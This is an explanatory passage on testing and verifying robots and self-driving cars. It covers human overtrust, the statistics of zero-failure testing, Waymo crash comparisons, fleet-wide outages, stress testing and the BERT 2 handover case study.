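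Researchers can also measure reliance. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people counted medicines while deciding whether to let a robot deliver by itself or steer it remotely. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. This choice is easy to record, but people may let the robot go alone either because they trust it or because they are busy counting.

Physiological signals are harder to fake. Holbrook and colleagues' virtual-reality system can record gaze, pupil size and grip strength. But wide pupils during a simulated shooting are probably a better sign of fear than of trust in the robot.

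Different measures of trust can give different results in the same experiment. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 people imagined going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat. Each person first watched a video of the robot preparing food either successfully or badly. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.0 after the good video and 2.5 after the bad one, but the choice of video made no significant difference to how often people later checked on the cat.

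The word "trust" has more than one meaning. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* distinguishes trust in a robot's performance from acceptance of it as a social partner. A patient may enjoy a robot's company without believing that it hands out the right pills. For a safety test, how people behave usually matters more than their answers to questionnaires, but those answers can help explain their behavior.

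### Supervisors of reliable machines

Many systems depend on a person to notice failures and take over. This safeguard tends to weaken as the system improves, because the person has less reason to keep watching.

If a machine fails in a fraction p of tasks and its supervisor catches a fraction c of those failures, the fraction of tasks with uncaught failures is p(1 − c). Suppose a robot fails once in 100 tasks and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures. One task in 1,000 then has an uncaught failure. If an improved robot fails only once in 200 tasks but the supervisor now catches just 60% of failures, the rate of uncaught failures doubles to two in 1,000, even though the robot fails half as often. The upgrade improves safety only if the supervisor still catches more than 80% of failures.

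Ullrich and colleagues measured how often participants checked on the cat. Each day of the imagined safari, participants chose between an enjoyable day trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10, while checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the fourth week the robot failed on three days in a row, and 58% of the cats died.

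If everyone had checked on a random third of days, only about 30% of the cats would have died. The checks were probably very uneven, with some people hardly checking at all, so the average number of checks made supervision look better than it was. After the failures, average trust fell to 3.4, but the average number of checks rose only to 2.6 in the fourth week, partly because that week included days before anyone knew of the problem.

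No real cat was at risk, and the experiment measured whether people chose to look, not whether they would notice a fault when they did. Checking less after three good weeks is fairly reasonable, but participants knew that the cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day would have saved it however reliable the robot was. A fixed schedule protects against overtrust because it doesn't depend on how much the supervisor trusts the robot.

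Drivers can also trust automation too much. Ullrich and colleagues describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention. The driver had believed the car could drive itself and admitted not concentrating on the traffic. Other customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel during demonstrations.

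Hancock and colleagues point out that a supervisor who has been away from the task may need time to understand what is going on. Engineers therefore have to test the supervisor and the machine together, with failures as rare as they will be in use. If a trial contains a failure every few minutes, the supervisor will probably stay alert and look more dependable than they would be on an ordinary shift.

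### Can the robot rely on the person?

When a person and a robot share control, the robot also has to judge when to rely on the person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that it should assess whether the person can do the task and what state they are in, including how tired they are. It can then decide when to step in. Some cars already do a simple version of this by tracking where drivers look and suggesting a break if they stare or barely move their eyes.

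A robot can also intervene too readily, as when a rehabilitation robot supports a patient too much for the exercise to help. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people may give a machine less control input as they come to trust it, so a robot that detects a weak grip on the controls may not be able to tell whether the user is confident, distracted or about to faint.

### Writing trust into a specification

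Wagner and Nayyar define overtrust in terms of risk. Suppose a robot's advice is wrong with probability p and following wrong advice causes a loss L. A person overtrusts the robot if they underestimate p, L or both. This helps explain why the evacuation results are hard to interpret. A volunteer who suspected a drill might have known the robot was unreliable but thought following it would do no harm.

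The definition isn't perfect. Someone who underestimates the chance of an error but greatly overestimates the damage may still be cautious enough. The definition also provides no way to measure what a person believes p and L to be.

A specification could restrict a person's reliance on a robot without mentioning their beliefs, for example by requiring that "whenever the person follows the robot's advice, the chance that the advice is wrong is at most 1%". An engineer could write this in a temporal logic, but a model checker would need a model of when people follow advice. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) presents such a model for people using an automated assistant to search drone images. The model learns from stored examples of past decisions. Its decisions about when to rely on the assistant matched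 human data well, which is promising, although it covers only one task.

Huang (2017), in *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, presented work with Marta Kwiatkowska on a temporal logic of trust. The logic builds on games with several players and an element of chance, and adds a model of the players' cognition. Including each player's beliefs in the system's state makes an already large state space larger.

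Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety and liveness properties can't capture these ideas. They also point out that people will trust a robot only if it is visibly safe. A robot arm that always stops 2 cm from a worker's face may satisfy its safety specification, but few workers would stay near it.

### Explanations, warnings and apologies

Having robots explain themselves may not fix poorly calibrated trust, because explanations can persuade people without informing them. In one simulated evacuation, people were more likely to follow a robot that gave explanations, even uninformative ones. In *Who Should I Believe?*, overtrust appeared whether the robot gave a little or a lot of information about itself.

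General warnings are also weak. The robot in the drone game introduced itself as fallible, yet most participants still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. In the cat experiment, people who had seen the bad video started with trust scores 3 points lower (out of 10) than those who had seen the good one, but after one week of successful feeding the gap was only 0.8 points. A warning at the start of a job may therefore have little effect by the time something goes wrong.

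A robot that expresses uncertainty about a particular answer should be more useful. If the warehouse robot warned the worker about every wet load, the worker could make 6.5 mistakes instead of 8.5. This works only if the robot can recognise the cases it handles badly. There is also some experimental evidence that people calibrate their trust better if they are shown a simple cue when they seem to be relying on a system too much or too little.

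Making people think before they see the advice may also reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures worked. However, participants in their own drone game committed to an answer before the robot gave its view, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is evidently not enough when people are unsure of themselves.

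Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake with an apology, a promise to do better or additional reasons to trust it. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, all of these could restore trust if the robot used them when it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it used them straight after the mistake.

Restoring trust with an apology can help or harm safety. The apology does not make the robot any better at finding the exit, so it improves calibration only if people had come to trust the robot too little. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion. People considered it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error.

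Trust may even recover without any attempt to repair it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made deliberate errors while performing a bathing task with younger adults. Their trust fell at first, then returned to its original level during the session, although the errors continued. Older adults showed no significant change in trust when a different robot made errors while feeding them. Because the two groups did different tasks, the difference may not be due to age.

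## How many trials would show that a system is safe enough?

People can match their trust to a robot's reliability only if someone has measured it. One way to measure it is to run the robot many times and count the failures. Showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of trials, even if the robot never fails.

Suppose a factory will accept a handover robot like BERT 2 only if it drops fewer than 1 in 1,000 table legs. Let p be the chance of a drop in each handover, and assume that p never changes and that one handover doesn't affect the next. The robot then completes n handovers without a drop with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a robot that only just misses the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of passing. So n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, here 95%. Taking logarithms gives

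n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.001, n rounds up to 2,995. At two minutes each, that is about 100 hours of handovers without a drop. For small p, n is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, so a requirement ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials.

The 95% means that a robot below the standard would rarely pass, not that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Even a robot twice as good as required, dropping 1 leg in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 handovers without a drop. A test that allows one drop needs about 4,740 handovers for the same confidence. Repeating the test until the robot passes weakens the evidence, because a robot that drops exactly 1 leg in 1,000 has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

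Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. Statistical model checking needs far more runs, 184 million, to estimate the rate to within 1 in 10,000.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do at least as well, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

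Measuring the death rate takes much longer. An estimate within 20% of the true value requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that self-driving cars had a low enough rate of deaths and injuries before they went on sale.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, objected that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. But Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. Both can be right, because a million miles may be enough to judge crashes in general,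 while even 10 million miles would produce only about 0.1 deaths at the fatality rate of human drivers.

### What the robotaxi record shows

These calculations are now out of date because companies have collected the miles by putting driverless cars into public service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to its safety data. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the crash reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and treat the human crash rate as known.

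| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The serious-injury figure is the least certain, because it rests on three crashes and because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, leaving a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

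Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even if Waymo had had none, the evidence that its rate is lower would fall just short of 95% confidence. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

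Waymo has an interest in how its record looks, but it publishes the data behind these figures, and its researchers have put the method through peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has also done an independent study. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 60–76% by the same Poisson method.

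The results differed between cities. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% above the human one in Austin. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce two or three crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

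Few other companies publish their mileage, and without it no one can calculate a crash rate from a list of a company's crashes.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found a 35% reduction for crashes in general. The two studies cover different years and outcomes. Both also had to account for unequal reporting, because robotaxi companies must report almost any contact to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated cars would have led a human driver to file a police report. A stricter or looser judgement would have changed the crash rate.

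For injury crashes, Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to allow for those not reported to the police, which one national estimate puts at 32%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries.

Location matters even more. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to do the same for time of day.

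The comparison also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. That makes it a sensible measure of the effect of replacing average driving, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The age of the cars seems to make only a small difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

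Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. This is a good argument about the crash rate, but it doesn't address how badly people are hurt in each crash.

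### The car under test keeps changing

The zero-failure formula assumes that p stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Its published results combine the miles from all releases, because splitting them into smaller groups would make the estimates less certain.

This matters less now that the fleet is larger. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. Human drivers would have about 3.5 serious-injury crashes over a month's mileage. One month without any would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the current release does better than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months with no deaths and no software changes.

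Most updates change only part of the software, so it would be wasteful to ignore all the evidence from earlier versions. But the formula doesn't determine how much of that evidence still counts, which is a matter of judgement. Insurers have a similar problem when they use a fleet's record elsewhere to price its liability in a new city.

Roads and weather change too. Waymo's record includes few freeway miles and no appreciable snowfall, in either the human or the robotaxi data. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company suspended its freeway service in 2026 because of construction zones. Millions of safe miles on city streets are weak evidence of how a car will handle a row of traffic cones at 65 miles per hour.

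### The San Francisco power cut

The formula also assumes that one trial doesn't affect another. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars blocked streets and that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits for the answer. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than the workers could handle them.

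This can happen suddenly. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 30 requests arrive per minute, nobody waits long, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a timeline that fits this pattern. Some traffic lights were out from noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. A tester who had watched the fleet until 4 p.m. would have seen hours of trials at dark lights without a notable problem.

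Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says it knows of only two cars that emergency workers had to move that day. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained at a March 2026 hearing that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

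Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power. These should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could cause a different bottleneck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the risk of hundreds of stalled cars blocking emergency vehicles.

### Why 800 cars are not 800 trials

In one hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car stalls independently on one night in 1,000. In another, a shared fault stalls all 800 cars on the same one night in 1,000. Both fleets average 0.8 stalled cars per night, and testing a single car can't distinguish them. But the first fleet will almost never have ten stalled cars at once, while the second will block the city about once every three years.

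Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It also reduces how much a tester can learn from a large fleet. If the results of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, m cars provide about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cars. With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. The December outage was roughly one trial of how a whole fleet copes with a city-wide power cut, however many lights the cars crossed.

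A second case followed within months. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports that nobody was injured and the police suspected a system failure. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) also puts the number at 100 or more. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for self-driving cars nationwide.

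Waymos stalled again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some had run out of battery, and crews took two hours to clear them, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Robotaxis from different companies have also got in one another's way. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) met on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and tried again, and none of them got through. This account comes from a single social-media video, which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 described in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). The following month, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, according to Alvarez's *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos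 in Austin* (2026).

These standoffs on public roads resemble the earlier example of two robots at a doorway, each waiting for the other to go first. Most such standoffs don't appear in the safety record above, because it counts crashes, and a car can block a street without hitting anything.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* lets testers learn about rare events from fewer trials by making those events common in a simulator and then correcting for the change.

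Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out suddenly, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000, and the car's sensor also reacts late, which happens 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, the car hits someone on 1 trip in 100,000. An ordinary simulation would need about 33 million trips to estimate this rate with a typical error of 5.5%.

Now let the pedestrian step out on half of the simulated trips, and let the sensor react late on half of them too. About a quarter of the trips end in a collision. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each collision by a weight, which is its probability on the road divided by its probability in the simulator:

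(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00004.

If 1,000 trips produce 250 collisions, the estimate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. The typical error is again about 5.5%, but this takes 1,000 trips instead of 33 million.

Unlike most shortcuts, this produces a failure rate, but the rate is only as accurate as the probabilities the tester started with. In the dark, pedestrians may be more likely to step out and sensors more likely to react late. If the sensor is late in 20% of the cases where someone steps out, the true risk is 20 times the estimate, and running more simulated trips will not reveal the error.

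The method can also miss a failure that the tester didn't think of. Suppose low sun blinds the car and causes a collision on 1 trip in 10,000, but the tester's settings produce low sun on only 1 simulated trip in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 simulated trips will then miss the failure 99% of the time. When it does, the estimate will look precise but be 11 times too low. The method also assumes that the simulated car fails when the real one would.

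### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best if the tester already knows roughly how the system fails. *Adaptive stress testing*, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for those failures automatically. In a driving simulator, for example, a learning algorithm controls conditions such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor errors, and searches for combinations that make the car crash.

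Without a penalty for unlikely events, such an algorithm would find absurd crashes, like a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a parked car. So at every step its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare disturbance. If the run ends without a crash, the algorithm also receives a big penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest total reward goes to the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash.

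For example, one crash might need a sudden step by a pedestrian (1 in 1,000) and one bad sensor reading (1 in 100), for a total log-probability of ln(0.00001), or about −11.5. Another might need three bad readings in a row, for a total of about −13.8. The first crash is more likely, so the algorithm will favour it, and an engineer should probably fix it first.

A crash found this way shows how the simulated system can fail, which is often more useful to an engineer than a failure rate. But it doesn't show how often the system fails. The most likely crash might have a probability of 1 in 100,000, while 1,000 different crashes with a probability of 1 in 10 million each would together be ten times as likely. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. This method can't rule out failures, whereas a model checker that finishes its search can rule them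 out in its model. The two sampling methods work well together, since the tester can use the crashes found by the search to choose which events to make more common when estimating the rate.

Testers can also take difficult cases from real records. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crashes human drivers have, but it doesn't cover problems specific to automated cars, such as blocking an intersection while waiting for a remote worker.

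### Near-misses

A *near-miss* is an event that almost became a crash, such as a car braking hard less than a second before it would have hit a cyclist. Near-misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester can see within weeks whether a new release has more of them. It is difficult to estimate the number of crashes from the number of near-misses.

Even if human drivers had one crash for every 1,000 near-misses, the ratio for a robotaxi could be different. A robotaxi with fast reactions may pass close to things and rarely hit them. One that fails to detect a cyclist won't brake, so it may crash without any near-misses beforehand.

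Waymo's record shows that the ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes can change. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes, including 58 serious ones. At the same ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes was too pessimistic in this case, but could just as easily be too optimistic for another system. The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones.

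A rise in near-misses is therefore a good reason to investigate a release, but a fall is weaker evidence that the release is safer. Comparing robotaxis' near-misses with those of human drivers is even harder. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarises found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians or cyclists, although Waymo's rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 93% below the human rate. Robotaxis record their surroundings constantly and most human drivers don't, so nobody has an equally good count of human drivers' close calls.

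## How far can models and simulations stand in for the real robot?

A simulated test or a formal proof is only as reliable as its model. The *reality gap* is the difference between a system's behavior in a model or simulator and its behavior in the world. Testing only real robots would avoid this gap, but *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, notes that field tests are nearly impossible to automate and can cover very few scenarios.

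Work on the handover robot BERT 2 gives an idea of how much time and effort formal models, simulations and real experiments take. Webster and colleagues described the handover in a formal model of about 300 lines, whose final version had 15,623 states. The model checker took 41 seconds to build the model and about a twentieth of a second to calculate how often the handover succeeds across all possible runs. A single run in their 3D simulator took 69 seconds, so 500 runs would take nearly ten hours one after another. For 100 handovers with people, the researchers needed ten volunteers, a motion-tracking laboratory and approval from an ethics committee.

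The slower methods are more realistic. The simulator runs the robot's actual control code and includes the weight and friction of the table leg. The formal model has no distances or speeds, so the model checker couldn't check three of the robot's requirements, including the speed limit near a person. Adding distances and speeds might have made the model too large to check.

*Coverage* is how much of the relevant behaviour a set of tests exercises. Model checking covers all the behaviour of a very simplified model of the handover, while experiments cover a small part of the real handover. Webster and colleagues therefore used model checking, simulation and experiments to test the same requirements and investigated whenever the results disagreed, an approach they call *corroborative verification and validation*.

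### Coverage-driven verification

Since a simulation can't cover everything, testers have to choose which runs are worth the time. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, borrowed a method from chip designers and applied it to BERT 2's handover. It uses four programs:

- The *test generator* writes a list of actions for the simulated person, such as calling the robot, waiting two seconds and then looking at the leg.
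- The *driver* turns each action into exact signals and movements in the simulator. For "look at the leg", it places the simulated head at a particular distance and angle.
- The *checker* tests every run against the requirements. For example, whenever the robot closes its hand, the checker measures how far away the person's hand is.
- The *coverage collector* records which lines of the robot's code have run, which checks have applied, and which combinations of human and robot behaviour have occurred.

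A *coverage hole* is anything that no test has exercised. Testers try to fill it with new tests, but a hole may also come from a fault in the robot's code, a badly written requirement or a simulator that can't produce the situation a test needs.

Without the coverage collector, a gap in test coverage can be mistaken for success. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), by Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, compared three ways of generating tests. Each cell in the table shows how many tests a check applied to and in how many of those the robot failed it.

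| Tests | Releases the leg when the person is ready | Doesn't close its hand too near the person | Moves slowly if it hits the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 0 | 46, failed 2 | 0 |
| 100 random, but the person always activates the robot | 0 | 100, failed 0 | 0 |
| 4 based on a formal model | 2, failed 0 | 4, failed 0 | 1, failed 1 |

In 200 random tests, the simulated person never did everything needed to make the robot let go of the leg, so those tests would have missed a serious bug in the code for letting go. For the last four tests, the researchers used a model checker to find runs of a formal model in which particular events happen, such as the robot releasing the leg. They had the simulated person perform the actions from those runs. These four tests triggered every check, and in one the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the 250 mm per second limit.

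Only the fully random tests caught the robot closing its hand too near the person. The model-based tests assumed a person who follows the handover procedure, whereas random actions can produce situations that no engineer thought of. Full coverage means only that each check applied at least once, so it doesn't show how often the robot fails.

### From 99.9995% to 88%

Webster and colleagues first used the formal model to measure how often the handover succeeds. They assumed that the person always looks, reaches and pulls correctly, and that each sensor is right 95% of the time. The handover succeeded with a probability of 99.9995%. It could fail only if the robot ran out of time while waiting for all three sensors to report that the person was ready.

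The researchers then ran 100 simulations, and only 80 succeeded. The failures were mainly due to the leg sometimes slipping out of the robot's hand as the robot grasped or carried it, which the researchers had not considered. They also had to correct their automatic check, which had started only once the sensors reported that the person was ready and so would have missed a leg that fell earlier.

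In a test of how often the leg really slips, the physical robot grasped and carried it 100 times, and the leg slipped three times. The formal model should therefore have included slipping, which happened far too often in the simulator.

The volunteers then tried the handover. Eight of them had experience in robotics. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then made ten attempts that counted. Of the 100 attempts, 88 succeeded, with individual scores ranging from 6 to 10. In seven of the 12 failures, the pressure sensing missed the person's pull. The tracking system lost the position of the leg in three, and the leg slipped in two.

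The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match. They replaced default values for weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic ones, and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the pressure sensing failed about as often as it had with the volunteers. Of 500 new simulations, 439 succeeded, or 87.8%.

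In one of the 500 simulated handovers, the robot's control program crashed because part of the software that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time and the program had no instructions for handling that. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100, so it is not surprising that the volunteers never encountered it. Webster and colleagues concede that the crash might happen only in simulation, for example because the computer is busier, but they treated it as a real fault to be cautious.

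### Why measured error rates changed almost nothing

The formal model still used guesses for the sensors' error rates, which were then replaced with the rates from the volunteer trials. The pressure sensing failed in 7 of the 98 handovers in which the leg didn't slip (7.1%), the location sensing in 3 (3.1%) and the gaze sensing in none. With these figures, the model's success rate was still 99.9995%.

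This is because the robot in the model could keep rereading its sensors until it ran out of time. Suppose, for simplicity, that all three sensors take new readings together. With the original guesses, all three are right with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, so one round of readings fails about 14% of the time. Six rounds in a row all fail with probability 0.14⁶, less than 1 in 100,000. With the measured rates, one round fails about 10% of the time, and six in a row all fail about once in a million. In both cases, the robot almost always succeeds eventually.

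But the failure rates were measured per handover, not per reading. A 7.1% failure rate for the pressure sensing meant that it had spoiled 7.1% of handovers, after all the readings the robot had taken. The sensing usually failed because a volunteer pulled too gently, and measuring the same gentle pull again would probably give the same result. The model treated these readings as independent, which is similar to counting 800 cars with the same software as 800 separate trials.

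Webster and colleagues changed the model so that each sensor gives only one result per handover. The success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the 2% chance of slipping brought it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash brought it to 88.0%.

### What each method missed

The table shows how four problems appeared in the three methods.

| Problem | Formal model | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
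| The leg slips | Missing until the researchers added it | Far too common before tuning, 1.6% after | 2 of 100 handovers |
| The control program crashes | Missing until the researchers added it | 1 of 500 runs | Never happened |
| The person isn't ready | No false reports of readiness | 53 of 500 runs, judged only by the sensors | Never happened |
| The robot is within 10 cm of the person | No distances in the model | Never happened | 90 handovers, all within the speed limit |

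The third row is the most worrying. Model checking showed that the robot in the corrected model never lets go too early. But the volunteers in the trials were always ready, so a sensor could never wrongly report that they were, and the researchers set the rate of such errors to zero. The simulation didn't test for these errors either, because its check relied on the same sensors.

None of the three methods tested whether a sensor error could make the robot drop the leg before the person had hold of it. In the original model, a guessed error rate of 5% made this a real risk when the person was nearly ready. In the corrected model the risk is zero, but only because nobody had collected any data on it. Asking a few volunteers to rest a hand on the leg without pulling would have been an easy way to start collecting that data.

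The same shortcut explains another difference between the simulated and real results. In 10 of 98 handovers with volunteers, the robot failed to hand over the leg even though the person was ready. This never happened in the 446 simulated runs in which the check applied. The simulated sensors made mistakes too, but the check didn't count those runs.

### How much does the agreement prove?

The three final figures are 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, which Webster and colleagues average to 87.9% ± 0.1%. They argue that agreement between different methods gives more confidence than the experiments alone.

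This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. The formal model's result is simply the product of the success rates that the researchers put into it:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The rates for pressure sensing, location sensing and grip come from the volunteer trials, and the rate for the control program comes from a simulator that the researchers had tuned to those trials. The formal model was therefore almost bound to give about 88%.

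The tuned simulator's total could have differed a little more from the volunteers' results, because the researchers adjusted the causes of failure and not the total itself, but they chose those adjustments to reproduce the same results. Some of the remaining errors also cancelled out. Location sensing failed slightly too often in the simulator (4.2% instead of 3.1%), while pressure sensing and the grip failed slightly too rarely. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match in the total makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

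The ± 0.1% measures how close the three figures are to one another, not the uncertainty in the robot's true success rate. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 80% to 93%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the attempts came from only ten people and attempts by the same person may be similar.

How often the robot breaks its starting speed limit is a more informative test of the simulator than the match at 88%, because the researchers didn't tune the simulator to reproduce it, so the prediction could have failed. In the volunteer trials, the robot broke the limit in 20 of the 98 handovers with usable recordings (20%). (The paper's text gives 78, the number of handovers that kept to the limit, as the number of violations, but its table shows 20.) In the simulator, the robot broke the limit in 63 of 500 runs (13%). The simulator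 therefore reproduced the problem but probably understated how common it was.

The comparison was most useful while the methods disagreed, because the disagreements led the researchers to the slipping leg, the late-starting check and the confusion between readings and handovers. A corrected model can also help with design. If engineers completely fixed the pressure sensing, the same multiplication without its first factor would give 94.8%, just short of the 95% that the hypothetical factory requires, so they would have to improve something else as well.

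*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes the same approach for automated vehicles. Developers of these vehicles would also be tempted to tune a model to a set of test drives and then count its match with those same drives as further evidence.

### What fresh data would add

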